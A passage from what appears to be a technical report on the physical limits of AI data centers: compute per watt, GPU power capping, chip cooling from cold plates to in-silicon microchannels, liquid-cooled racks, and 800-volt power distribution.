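Other parts of the model look optimistic. The industry roadmap's values for three of the inputs are at the pessimistic end of the model's ranges, with unchanged wire capacitance, gates 38 nanometres apart and a supply voltage of 0.6 volts. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the formula gives only about 11 times the H100's compute per watt. Chipmakers would reach that in seven to ten years at the recent rates. To approach a 207-fold gain, they would need much lower voltages and smaller devices than the roadmap expects by 2037, or designs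 that charge far fewer wires.

Memory is a more serious omission. The wire term covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading memory at an H100's full 3.3 terabytes per second takes about 130 watts, nearly a fifth of the chip's TDP. If engineers eliminated every other use of energy but each operation still needed the same memory traffic, compute per watt could rise only about fivefold. So the 207-fold estimate is best read as a limit for arithmetic. Whole systems can approach it only if memory also improves or programs use it much less.

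Ho and colleagues' figure covers only ordinary chips, not reversible circuits, analog and optical computing, or calculation inside memory, which is one of the approaches Chen and colleagues recommend. Even ordinary chips would allow enormous growth if energy supply were no obstacle. Ho and colleagues calculate that, at their central estimate, a year of the world's primary energy use would power about 10^35 FLOP, or ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4. Over the next decade, the rate at which efficiency improves matters more than its eventual limit.

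### Running chips below full power

Operators can also get more computing from a watt by running their chips more slowly. A slower clock lets a chip run at a lower voltage, so its power falls faster than its speed. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000, so until recently it made sense to run chips as fast as possible. Slowing them down starts to make sense once a site has all the power it can get and its owner can still buy more chips.

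Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta made this choice for a 150-megawatt data center with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The planners wanted to maximise the number of GPUs multiplied by the speed of each. Their simulations of large training jobs gave these results:

| Power limit per GPU | Speed of each GPU | Total for the site |
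|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

The site gains 9 percent at 1,000 watts. It would gain 14 percent if only the GPUs used power, but each additional GPU also needs a share of the CPUs, network cards and switches, which don't use less power when the GPU slows down. Meta budgeted about 1,370 watts of rack power for each GPU limited to 960 watts, excluding the main network.

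Lowering the power limit on GPUs slows training only a little at first, because many parts of a training job don't depend on the limit. Memory bandwidth and the time GPUs spend waiting for data from one another are the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200. At 800 watts, memory bandwidth drops by 15 percent, so training slows much more.

Meta planned to limit each GPU to 960 watts, 80 percent of its maximum. In its planning model, the site could hold 86,000 GPUs at that setting, compared with 74,000 at full power, and would do about 11 percent more work. Limits on the network switches kept the actual number at around 83,000. After installation, engineers found that the electricity readings from the racks' power supplies were too high. They raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which made the expected jobs another 2 to 3 percent faster.

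A gain of around 10 percent is useful, but it equals only about three months of improvement at 1.4 times a year, and an operator can make the change only once. Meta's plan also needed 16 percent more GPUs to get 11 percent more computing, so a company short of chips rather than power would do better to run them at full speed. Choosing a newer generation of GPU made a far larger difference. In the same planning model, GB200s at 960 watts did 1.9 times as much work as H100s on the same 150 megawatts.

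NVIDIA says a power-saving mode for its B200 chip cuts power by up to 15 percent, slows the chip by at most 3 percent and raises a data center's output by up to 13 percent. The company also offers DSX MaxLPS, a set of site designs and software for managing power across a whole data center. Operators normally reserve enough power for every rack to run at its peak, although the racks rarely all do so at once. MaxLPS moves unused power to the racks that need it, which NVIDIA claims lets a site hold up to 40 percent more GPUs.

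That claim applies only to sites that can cool their racks with liquid at 45°C, which can leave more power for computing. Nvidia acknowledges that training offers less headroom than inference. Forty percent more GPUs doesn't mean 40 percent more computing, because they all share the same power. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a guide for customers testing the system, tells them to treat 40 percent only as a starting point for an experiment.

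Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reports Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt site whose 40,000 Rubin GPUs deliver up to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second for 4-bit training. The outlet believes the performance figures are estimates, not measurements. At that rate, the whole site would perform 14 trillion FLOP per joule. An H100 performs about 1.2 trillion at 8 bits if it needs 1,700 watts in total, as Epoch AI assumes. The gain would therefore be twelvefold in about four years, with roughly a factor of 2 coming from the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

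The example also works only if the GPUs don't all run at full power at once. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting, or nearly 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. Dividing 100 megawatts among 40,000 GPUs gives each one 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling. An operator serving many different users can expect their busy periods to fall at different times, but a large training job tends to run all its GPUs at high power at the same time.

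## Getting heat out of the chip

At its highest power setting, a Rubin GPU reportedly gives off up to 2,300 watts, most of it from two pieces of silicon that together would fit in a square 4 centimetres wide. The heat starts in the transistors and passes through the rest of the silicon, a thin layer of interface material, a metal lid, a second layer of interface material and the base of a cold plate, which is a metal block with narrow channels inside. Coolant flowing through the channels carries the heat away. Heat crosses each layer only if one side is hotter than the other, and these temperature differences add up to determine how hot the transistors get.

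### Thermal resistance

Engineers describe the whole path with one number, its thermal resistance:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is measured in kelvins per watt (K/W), and a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius. Coolant can enter a Rubin rack at up to 45°C, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. If the chip may run at 85–100°C, it can be 40–55 degrees hotter than the incoming coolant. A 1,000-watt chip therefore needs a thermal resistance below about 0.040–0.055 K/W, and a 2,300-watt chip needs one below about 0.017–0.024 K/W.

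*High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI* (Tuckerman and Pease, 1981) divides thermal resistance into three parts: conduction through the solid layers, convection from the channel walls into the coolant, and the warming of the coolant.

The coolant's temperature rise is the easiest to calculate. Parker says the coolant leaves at roughly 55°C. That is 10 degrees warmer than when it enters, so the silicon nearest the outlet has 10 degrees less margin before it overheats. A 2,300-watt chip needs about 3.4 litres of coolant a minute to hold the rise to 10 degrees. Doubling the flow would halve the rise, but the pumps would use more power.

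The temperature drop across a solid layer is the heat flux times the thickness, divided by the material's conductivity. At 144 watts per square centimetre, Rubin's average as calculated below, each tenth of a millimetre of silicon adds about 1 degree and each millimetre of copper about 3.5. Interface materials are much thinner but conduct far less well. In an example at 100 watts per square centimetre from Electronics Cooling's *Heat Sink Design for High Heat Flux Applications* (2023), 0.03 millimetres of good thermal grease adds 7.3 degrees. The 0.1-millimetre rubbery pad it replaced would have added about 56 degrees, more than the whole temperature allowance for a Rubin chip.

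The same grease would add 10.5 degrees at Rubin's heat flux. Metals such as indium and gallium would add only 1 to 5 degrees, based on the thicknesses and conductivities that Electronics Cooling lists. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that Nvidia has switched to liquid metal between Rubin's lid and its cold plate. The metal corrodes copper, so Nvidia plates both surfaces with gold.

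That leaves convection, which Tuckerman and Pease identified as the main obstacle. The heat that crosses each unit area of channel wall, per degree of difference between wall and coolant, is

h = Nu × k / D

where k is the coolant's conductivity and D is the effective width of the channel. Nu, the Nusselt number, depends mostly on the channel's shape and usually lies between 3 and 9. So halving the width of the channels doubles the heat that each square centimetre of wall can pass on.

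However, narrow channels are hard to push liquid through. If the pressure and the channels' proportions stay the same, halving their width cuts the total flow to an eighth, so the coolant warms up more. For a 1-square-centimetre chip and a pressure of about two atmospheres, Tuckerman and Pease calculated that the best width was 57 micrometres, thinner than most human hair. Cold plates have only recently become this fine. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia cut the channel spacing from 150 micrometres to 100 for Rubin, the same spacing Tuckerman and Pease used in 1981.

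### From 400 watts to 2,300

| GPU | Year | TDP | Total die area | Average heat flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 826 mm² | 48 W/cm² |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 814 mm² | 86 W/cm² |
| B200, in the GB200 | 2024 | 1,200 W | about 1,600 mm² | 75 W/cm² |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,400 W | about 1,600 mm² | 88 W/cm² |
| Rubin, efficient setting | 2026 | 1,800 W | about 1,600 mm² | 113 W/cm² |
| Rubin, highest setting | 2026 | 2,300 W (reported) | about 1,600 mm² | 144 W/cm² |

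The A100's 400 watts comes from NVIDIA's datasheet, and its die area comes from the hardware database TechPowerUp, which also gives both figures for the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* gives 1,200 and 1,400 watts for Blackwell. Blackwell and Rubin each have two dies of about the largest size chipmakers can print, which HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts at around 800 square millimetres.

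Rubin's 2,300 watts is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* says the figure first appeared in an unofficial report from the investment bank KeyBanc, and that Nvidia had originally announced 1,800 watts. Chu and colleagues explain that both figures apply to the same chip. Nvidia offers 1,800 watts for the best performance per watt and 2,300 for the most performance, and customers can choose any limit up to the maximum. Nvidia's datasheet of June 2026 lists no TDP for the chip, and its published comparisons assume 1,800 watts.

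On these figures, power per chip has risen almost sixfold in six years, far faster than the 15-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data center GPUs over a longer period. Average heat flux has only tripled, because Nvidia doubled the silicon area. Heat flux hardly changed between the H100 and Blackwell, then rose by about 60 percent with Rubin.

The heat fluxes in the table are probably too high for the compute dies, because TDP also includes the memory stacks beside them. If Rubin's memory used 5 picojoules per bit, as estimated in the previous section, reading it at the full 22 terabytes per second would take 880 watts, and the compute dies would average about 90 watts per square centimetre. The true average is likely between that and the table's figure, because newer memory may well use less energy per bit and some of that energy turns to heat in the GPU's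 own memory circuits.

None of these averages is extreme by historical standards. The cores of the 2008 Intel processor in the dark silicon study also gave off about 113 watts per square centimetre, although that figure leaves out the cooler parts of the chip. The area giving off heat has changed more than the power density, from about 1 square centimetre for Intel's cores to 16 for Rubin's dies.

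### Hot spots and stacked memory

A chip has to slow down when its hottest point reaches the temperature limit, even if the rest is much cooler. Heat is most concentrated where circuits switch most often, and designers cannot spread those circuits out without lengthening the wires between them. In a demonstration by Frore Systems, a company that makes cold plates, a hot spot giving off 600 watts per square centimetre reached 94.1°C on a chip with a limit of 105°C, according to Wccftech's *Frore Systems Demos Liquidjet Coldplate With Up To 1950W TDP Cooling*. That heat density is about four times Rubin's average. Frore advertises it as roughly twice what traditional cold plates can handle, according to Club386's *Frore Systems’ LiquidJet cooling tackles AI data centre demands*. That would put the limit for traditional cold plates at around 300 watts per square centimetre.

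Frore also showed its plate holding a Rubin chip at 80.5°C with coolant entering at around 40°C. If the chip was drawing the full 1,950 watts in Wccftech's headline, the total thermal resistance was 0.021 K/W. At that resistance, a chip drawing 2,300 watts with 45°C coolant would reach about 93°C. This is a vendor's demonstration, but it suggests that a good cold plate can cool Rubin with a small margin.

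In *Burning Cash* (July 2026), Frore Systems made the stronger claim that its plate keeps GPU dies 6 to 12 degrees cooler than a conventional one and that this yields 10 to 25 percent more AI output per watt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*, the claim for Rubin rests on an analytical model in which a 10-degree reduction gives about 15 percent more output.

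Cooling a chip does reduce wasted power, because leakage current roughly doubles with every 10-degree rise. But halving the leakage would raise output per watt by 15 percent only if leakage initially made up about 26 percent of the chip's power. That is close to the share Horowitz and colleagues considered optimal in 2005, but newer transistors leak far less. If leakage is 5 percent of Rubin's power, a 10-degree reduction would raise output per watt by less than 3 percent. The temperature claim is plausible, but the output claim needs to be confirmed by measurement.

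Memory tolerates less heat than logic. An AI accelerator's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away faster as the temperature rises, so the memory has to rewrite its contents regularly to avoid losing them. Above 85°C, it typically has to do this twice as often, which takes time and energy away from useful reads. A GPU die can run at 95°C, but the memory next to it needs to stay cooler, even though both usually sit under the same cold plate.

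The memory also comes in stacks, and a cold plate touches only the top of each one. Suppose every layer in a stack gives off the same heat and has the same thermal resistance. The heat of the bottom layer crosses every layer above it, the heat of the next layer crosses one fewer, and so on. For n layers, the temperature rise inside the stack is proportional to

1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1) / 2

so going from 4 layers to 8 makes it 3.6 times as large. Memory makers can build tall stacks because each layer gives off little heat.

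Logic gives off far more heat. If Nvidia stacked Rubin's two dies instead of placing them side by side, the same 2,300 watts would have to leave through 8 square centimetres, or 288 watts per square centimetre. With a cold plate that performed as well per unit area as Frore's did in the demonstration, the temperature would rise by about 95 degrees and the chip would reach 140°C, with the lower die even hotter.

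Designers still want to stack logic and memory, as Chen and colleagues recommend, to shorten the distance data travels. Stacking would reduce the heat from moving data, so the comparison with two full-power Rubin dies is pessimistic. Still, a designer who stacks chips today has to keep the power of each layer well below that of a separate chip.

For now, companies are adding silicon by placing more dies side by side. The roadmap in Tom's Hardware listed Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip, at 3,600 watts. With the four dies then planned, its average heat flux would have been 113 watts per square centimetre, the same as Rubin's at 1,800 watts. HWCooling says Nvidia has reportedly cancelled the four-die package for technical reasons, so this approach has difficulties too.

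### Other ways to remove the heat

The simplest change is to take off the lid, which removes a layer of metal and one of the two interface layers. *Heat-transfer microstructures for integrated circuits* describes an old laboratory heat sink that touched the bare chip directly. Liquid partly filled its micrometre-wide grooves, and the liquid's surface tension pulled the chip's polished back against the heat sink. At 300 watts over 1 square centimetre, the joint had a measured resistance of 0.022 K/W, so the temperature dropped 6.6 degrees across it. At Rubin's average flux, the drop would be about 3 degrees, compared with 10.5 for grease.

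However, the lid also spreads heat away from hot spots and keeps the package from warping. Nvidia gave Rubin a new two-part lid and added a stiffener. Tom's Hardware reports that large cloud companies are considering using GPUs without lids in production.

In two-phase cooling, the coolant boils as it passes the chip. A gram of water absorbs more than 50 times as much heat when it boils away as when it warms by 10 degrees, and its temperature stays constant while it boils. However, engineers choose a liquid that boils 10 to 40 degrees below the chip's target temperature, and most such liquids absorb much less heat than water. Above a limit called the critical heat flux, a film of vapour covers the surface and insulates it. By 1984, experimenters had exceeded 100 watts per square centimetre by boiling a fluorocarbon liquid on a stud covered with miniature fins. Pumping the liquid through channels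 can raise the limit further.

Two-phase cooling competes with ordinary liquid cooling, which keeps improving. CoolIT Systems' *15kW Coldplate* (2026) announces a plate that can remove 15 kilowatts without boiling, and claims this is more than ten times what the most powerful AI GPUs need. It is 6.5 times Rubin's 2,300 watts, so the comparison only works for Blackwell. The total is also hard to interpret without the plate's area and the chip's temperature, since a bigger plate can remove more heat at the same heat flux. Nvidia's design for Rubin uses a mixture of water and propylene glycol that stays liquid.

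The most effective method on record is to cut the channels into the silicon. Tuckerman and Pease etched channels about 50 micrometres wide and 300 micrometres deep into the back of a silicon wafer, sealed them with a glass cover and pumped water through. A thin-film heater on the front simulated the circuits. At 790 watts per square centimetre, the hottest point was 71 degrees above the incoming water, a resistance of 0.090 K/W over 1 square centimetre. Some researchers had suggested a physical limit of about 20 watts per square centimetre for arrays of chips. With the same cooling performance per unit area, Rubin's dies would warm up by only 13 degrees, although larger dies would need several sets of channels or more pressure. In *Microchannel Heat Sinks*, Phillips reports that channels in indium phosphide let arrays of lasers dissipate more than 1,000 watts per square centimetre.

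In 2025 Microsoft tested this method on modern chips, including a GPU and a server that ran the services behind a simulated video meeting. Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter*, an article on the company's website, reports that the channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and reduced the GPU's maximum temperature rise by 65 percent. The two figures describe nearly the same result, because a 65 percent smaller rise at the same power means that thermal resistance is 2.9 times lower. *Liquid cooling for CPUs*, from heise online, criticizes Microsoft for publishing only relative improvements, which can't be compared properly with the 1981 figures without the wattages and temperatures.

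Microsoft's engineers spent much of their effort on problems that don't arise with a heater on a test wafer. The channels had to be deep enough not to clog, but not so deep that the weakened silicon might crack. The team went through four designs in a year and also had to develop a leak-proof package and a way to add the etching to chip manufacturing. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s In-Chip Microfluidics Technology Resets the Limits of AI Cooling* lists manufacturing at scale, common standards and reliability as unsolved. Microsoft was still working with chip manufacturers to bring the method into production when it announced the tests.

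A Microsoft programme manager told Bolgar that anyone still relying heavily on traditional cold plates could be "stuck" in as little as five years. CoolIT, which sells cold plates, says they have plenty of room left. Both companies have something to promote, but the 1981 measurements make it hard to believe that liquid cooling is near a physical limit. The remaining problem is to make it reliable and cheap enough for millions of chips.

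### What a limit per chip would cost

If cooling had held Rubin to 1,800 watts, customers would have lost little. Chu and colleagues report that the 2,300-watt setting raises a rack's power by 20 percent and its performance by much less. Twenty percent more racks at 1,800 watts would do more work for the same electricity, though the extra chips would need more network links and would exchange data more slowly. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows 20 percent in less than two months.

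Owners can make up for cooling limits by buying more chips only if manufacturers can supply them. When chips are scarce but electricity isn't, owners can't replace the computing they lose to cooling limits, so better cold plates directly raise total compute.

Per-chip heat limits could matter most for long-term forecasts when designers stack logic and memory. Much of the remaining room to improve compute per watt comes from moving data shorter distances, but heat restricts how closely designers can put logic and memory together. If they can't cool the stacks, they could make up for the lost computing with more chips of the present kind, but this would use more electricity.

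## Cooling and wiring racks that draw hundreds of kilowatts

A GB200 rack draws about 132 kilowatts in a cabinet that covers half a square metre of floor. Nvidia puts all 72 GPUs in one cabinet because of the cables that connect them. It could instead spread them across nine cabinets of eight, each drawing about 15 kilowatts, and an ordinary machine room could cool them with fans.

### What a looser layout loses

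GPUs that share the work of one large model exchange intermediate results many times a second. Copper cable carries this traffic cheaply and with little power, but signals fade along it, sooner at higher data rates. At the speeds Nvidia uses, a plain copper cable reaches about two metres. Beyond that, engineers use optical fibre, which needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia estimated that optical links inside the GB200 rack would have added about 20 kilowatts, or 15 percent of the rack's power.

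Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack over copper, but only about 50 gigabytes a second through the network between racks. Suppose a GPU calculates for 5 milliseconds and then has to send 0.9 gigabytes before it can continue. Within the rack, sending takes 1 millisecond, so the whole step takes 6. Over the network, sending takes 18 milliseconds, so the step takes 23, nearly four times as long.

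Real jobs lose much less than this because programmers keep the heaviest traffic inside the fast group and let GPUs calculate while other data is on its way. Developers trained very large models on H100 servers, which connect only eight GPUs over the fast links.

Designers can also spread the chips out a little and still connect them with copper cables. One version of Nvidia's GB200 system has 36 GPUs in each of two neighbouring racks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the pair would use about 10 kilowatts more than a single full rack, mostly for extra switches. Halving the density would therefore raise power by about 8 percent. Compute growing fourfold a year increases by that much in three weeks.

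Nvidia's rivals also join chips across a whole rack. Chu and colleagues list Amazon's Trainium 3, AMD's Helios and Google's TPUs as examples, and Google was doing this before the GB200 existed.

### How much air a rack needs

The flow of coolant a rack needs follows from one equation:

heat removed per second = mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

A kilogram of air absorbs about 1,005 joules for each degree it warms, and a cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms. If the air warms by 15°C passing through a 132-kilowatt rack, the fans have to move 132,000 / (1,005 × 15) = 8.8 kilograms a second, or 7.3 cubic metres. A kilogram of water absorbs 4,186 joules per degree, so 3.2 kilograms a second, or about 190 litres a minute, can cool the same rack while warming by only 10°C. That much water can flow through a pipe 5 centimetres wide at a brisk walking pace.

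| Rack | Power | Air at a 15°C rise | Water at a 10°C rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 8 kW | 0.4 m³/s | 11 L/min |
| Four air-cooled H100 servers | 41 kW | 2.3 m³/s | 59 L/min |
| GB200 | 132 kW | 7.3 m³/s | 190 L/min |
| Rubin, highest setting | 227 kW | 12.5 m³/s | 325 L/min |
| Kyber, as Nvidia first announced it | 600 kW | 33 m³/s | 860 L/min |

Air could cool any of these racks, but fan power would rise much faster than the heat load. The pressure needed to push air through a given set of passages rises with roughly the square of the flow, so fan power rises with roughly the cube. If the fans in the 41-kilowatt rack work against 250 pascals of pressure at 50 percent efficiency, they use about 1.1 kilowatts. To remove 132 kilowatts of heat through the same passages, they would need 3.2 times the flow and about 33 times the power, or 38 kilowatts. That is more than a quarter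 of what the computers use, and the fans' own heat would add to the load.

Published estimates of where air cooling stops being practical range from about 20 kilowatts per rack to more than 50. Schneider Electric, which sells air and liquid cooling, recommends liquid cooling above about 20 kilowatts. Nvidia's design for air-cooled H100 servers put four in a rack, for a total of about 41 kilowatts. Makers of rear-door heat exchangers, which are radiators that cool the air as it leaves the rack, quote capacities of 50 kilowatts or more.

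The estimates differ mainly because they assume different buildings and servers. A room that supplies every rack through the same raised floor runs short of air at much lower rack power than one with sealed aisles. Letting the air warm by 25°C instead of 15°C cuts the required flow by 40 percent, but the chips at the back run hotter. Taller servers have room for bigger heat sinks and slower fans, but fewer chips fit in each rack. Rear-door heat exchangers need water pipes, so their limit isn't strictly a limit of air cooling alone.

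Chip power matters too, because a small, hot chip needs a large heat sink even in an otherwise empty rack. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) describes densely packed 500-watt CPUs as a challenge for air cooling.

### A gigawatt of mostly air-cooled chips

Amazon's gigawatt campus at New Carlisle shows that a company can build large AI data centers without very dense racks. Amazon filled the first buildings there with Trainium2 chips in air-cooled servers, and it cools those buildings mainly with outside air. Its largest copper-linked group of Trainium2 has 64 chips across two racks. At about 500 watts each, the 32 chips in one rack draw around 16 kilowatts, not counting the CPUs and network cards.

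A company can therefore build a site of about a gigawatt with racks several times less dense than Nvidia's. The campus has less compute per watt than Colossus 2, but more because Colossus 2 uses newer chips than because of the cooling. Amazon has still designed a liquid-cooled system for Trainium 3, so it evidently considers tighter packing worth the extra work now that it has the choice.

### The liquid loop and how it fails

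In direct-to-chip liquid cooling, coolant circulates between the chips and a nearby coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. The unit sends cool liquid to vertical pipes called manifolds at the back of each rack. Hoses or push-in connectors lead from the manifold to each tray, where the liquid passes through the cold plates and returns warm. The heat exchanger then transfers the heat to a separate loop of water that runs through the building. The two liquids never mix, so dirt in the building's pipes can't reach the chips.

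This separation is useful because the channels in a cold plate are so fine that corrosion, bacteria or scraps of sealant can block them. A partly blocked plate lets one chip overheat while the rest of the rack looks normal. Operators filter the coolant, add chemicals that slow corrosion and bacterial growth, and test it regularly. They also avoid mixing metals that corrode each other. Leaks are the more obvious danger, and they are likely at the connectors because technicians open these whenever they replace a tray. A leak can destroy a tray worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so racks have sensors that detect liquid and valves that shut off the flow.

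The loop also leaves little time to react to a failure. If a GPU's cold plate contains half a kilogram of copper and 50 millilitres of coolant, the two together absorb about 400 joules per degree. When the pumps stop, a 1,200-watt GPU would heat them by 3 degrees a second and use up a 40-degree margin in about 13 seconds. A 2,300-watt Rubin GPU would use it up in about 7 seconds. If the pumps keep running but the building's water stops, a loop with 100 litres of coolant per GB200 rack warms by 10 degrees in about half a minute.

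Chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, so a pump failure is more likely to interrupt a training run than to ruin the hardware. Operators install spare pumps and run them from batteries. Google, which has used liquid cooling for longer than most, reports that its coolant distribution units have been available about 99.999 percent of the time since 2020, which amounts to about five minutes of downtime a year. Good engineering can therefore make the loop very reliable, though a less experienced operator may not do as well.

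### How far liquid cooling has spread

Google introduced liquid cooling for its TPUs in 2018, with the third generation. Most other companies kept using air until Nvidia's GB200, which all but requires liquid. In HPE's version of the GB200 rack, liquid removes 115 kilowatts of heat and air removes the other 17, which comes from parts such as drives and network cards. Each GB200 rack therefore still needs about as much air cooling as two ordinary racks.

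The Rubin generation removes the remaining fans. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia unveils its vision for gigawatt 'AI factories'* (2025) describes its rack as completely liquid-cooled. In October 2026 Nvidia gave its rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs for anyone to use. In *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, Dotson (2026) reports that the designs include fanless bays for network equipment and liquid connectors that align themselves when a technician slides in a tray. Joe DeLaere, who works on AI infrastructure at Nvidia, told Dotson that the real bottleneck was "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories."

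Liquid-cooling standards can help a data center owner who has installed one company's pipes buy the next rack from another. China wrote its first national one in 2026, according to Li (2026), *China writes its first national liquid-cooling standard as AI racks approach 1MW*.

Most of the world's racks draw far less power than these. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators, found in 2024 that the average rack drew less than 8 kilowatts and that most sites had no rack above 30 kilowatts. Only around a fifth of operators used any direct liquid cooling.

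These figures are weak evidence about AI, because a survey of operators gives a small company's server room the same weight as a gigawatt campus. An average over racks can also be misleading. If 95 percent of racks draw 8 kilowatts and 5 percent draw 130, the average is only 14 kilowatts, but the dense racks use 46 percent of the power. Low averages do show that existing buildings can rarely house the new racks without major work. A company with 100 megawatts of older data center space can't just fill it with GB200s, even though the electricity is already there.

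### Why wiring becomes a problem

Electric current equals power divided by voltage. Nvidia's present racks distribute power at 54 volts through a busbar, a copper bar that runs up the back of the cabinet and feeds each tray. At 132 kilowatts, the bar carries about 2,400 amperes. At 600 kilowatts, it would carry 11,000 amperes, roughly the combined limit of the main breakers in fifty or more American homes.

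A conductor gives off heat equal to its resistance times the square of the current. If a busbar loses 1 percent of the power in a 132-kilowatt rack, or 1.3 kilowatts, the same bar in a 600-kilowatt rack at the same voltage would lose 27 kilowatts, about twenty times as much, and would need its own cooling. Engineers could use thicker copper, but at a typical 2 amperes per square millimetre, carrying the larger rack's 11,000 amperes would take a solid bar about 7.5 centimetres wide and equally thick, plus another for the return current.

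At 800 volts, a 600-kilowatt rack draws 750 amperes. Because the voltage is 14.8 times higher, the same conductor loses about 1/220 as much power, so the busbar in the example would waste around 125 watts. A copper bar 2 centimetres square would also carry the current, but it would waste more.

Power supplies also take up space that computers could use. In a conventional rack, they sit beside the servers and convert alternating current (AC) from the building into direct current (DC) for the busbar. The more power the rack draws, the more space they need. ServerNews' *Vertiv дополнила серию решений для электропитания 800 В DC* (2026) describes a rack by the equipment maker Vertiv that contains only power equipment, with 30 supply modules of 30 kilowatts each. At that density, supplies for a 600-kilowatt rack would fill two thirds of a cabinet.

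### The move to 800 volts

Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026) divide the change into three stages in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Companies first move the power supplies and batteries into a separate "power rack" beside the computers. It converts 480-volt AC to 800-volt DC, and owners can keep it when they replace the computers. They can also reuse their present trays by converting the 800 volts back to about 48 inside an existing type of rack. This arrangement frees space for more computers but doesn't solve the busbar problem, so racks near a megawatt need trays that accept 800 volts directly.

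In the next stage, the whole building distributes DC. One large converter replaces the many power racks, and batteries can connect to the DC lines without converters to and from AC. Finally, a solid-state transformer would replace the conventional transformer between the building and the grid. It uses fast electronic switches and a much smaller magnetic core. Lee and colleagues say these devices still need to become more reliable before they can completely replace conventional transformers.

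Converting power fewer times wastes less of it, but the gain is modest. Removing one stage with 98 percent efficiency leaves about 2 percent more power for the computers. That is worth millions of dollars a year at a large site, but compute growing fourfold a year grows by the same 2 percent in only five days. The main benefit of 800 volts is that it makes dense racks possible.

Distributing power at 800 volts DC also brings new hazards. International rules class direct current up to 120 volts as extra-low voltage, which limits the danger from touching it, and 800 volts is far above that. A DC circuit is also harder to break than an AC one. AC falls to zero a hundred or more times a second, which helps put out the arc that forms when a switch opens, while a DC arc keeps burning until something stretches or cools it enough. Some companies prefer +400 and −400 volts, which keeps each conductor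 within 400 volts of ground.

GPU circuits run below 1 volt, so a 2,300-watt Rubin at 0.8 volts draws almost 2,900 amperes. No busbar could carry that current across a rack efficiently, so designers put the final voltage converters within centimetres of the chip, where they compete for space with memory and cold plates. Converting 800 volts to 0.8 in one step is difficult. Lee and colleagues report that most current designs, which start from 48 volts, already use two steps.

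### When thousands of GPUs pause together

In a large training run, the GPUs tend to calculate at the same time and then exchange results at the same time. Their power draw drops during the exchange and jumps back afterwards, and these changes add up across a whole site.

If each of the 4,700 racks in the earlier 1 GW example drew 60 kilowatts less when its GPUs paused, the site's draw would fall by about 280 megawatts in a fraction of a second, then rise just as fast when they resumed. Song and colleagues report that Alberta's grid operator lets large loads change by only 10 megawatts a minute, while Denmark's allows up to 60. At those rates, the same change would take 28 minutes in Alberta and nearly 5 in Denmark.

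The fastest power fluctuations cause problems on the chip itself. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki describe spikes lasting microseconds when many circuits start working at once. The supply voltage dips during a spike, which can cause errors, so designers set it slightly higher than the circuits need. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 5 percent margin raises dynamic power by about 10 percent, even between spikes.

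Fluctuations can also make a rack's DC supply unstable. Converters inside a tray keep their output constant, so when the incoming voltage falls they draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. Song and colleagues list such constant-power loads among the main causes of instability. In the simplest model, power P reaches the load at voltage V through a cable with resistance R and inductance L, and a capacitor C steadies the voltage. Small disturbances die out only if

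C > L × P / (R × V²)

With the same cable, raising the voltage from 54 to 800 volts cuts the required capacitance by a factor of 220. The capacitor doesn't get much smaller, though, because the energy it holds, which is proportional to C × V², stays the same.

Longer swings require more storage. Nvidia added capacitors to the power supplies of its GB300 racks, the successors to the GB200, that store about 65 joules per GPU. That can supply a B300's full 1,400 watts for about 46 milliseconds. Offsetting a 60-kilowatt drop for one second would take about 830 joules per GPU, 13 times as much. Batteries can easily cover that. Those in Vertiv's power rack can supply the computers for at least 50 seconds, which at 900 kilowatts takes 12.5 kilowatt-hours, perhaps a fifth of the capacity of an electric car's battery.

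Operators can also smooth the load with software. They can limit how quickly GPUs increase their power, or have them run pointless calculations during pauses so that their power doesn't fall. The second method wastes electricity, which makes it a poor choice for a site already short of power. Energy storage costs more upfront but leaves that power for useful work. Load swings add equipment and some waste to a big training site, but they don't limit its size.

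### Kyber and the dates for 800 volts

Nvidia designed its next rack, Kyber, around the 800-volt supply. It announced Kyber in 2025 as a 600-kilowatt rack with 144 chip packages, each containing four GPU dies. Later that year, Nvidia said the rack would connect 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, counting each die as one, and that more than 20 partners were showing equipment for 800-volt data centers. Foxconn was already planning a 40-megawatt data center of this kind in Taiwan. heise online's *Kyber Rack* reports that Nvidia said in March 2026 that Rubin Ultra would start in the second half of 2027, with up to 144 of the chips in one system without cables.

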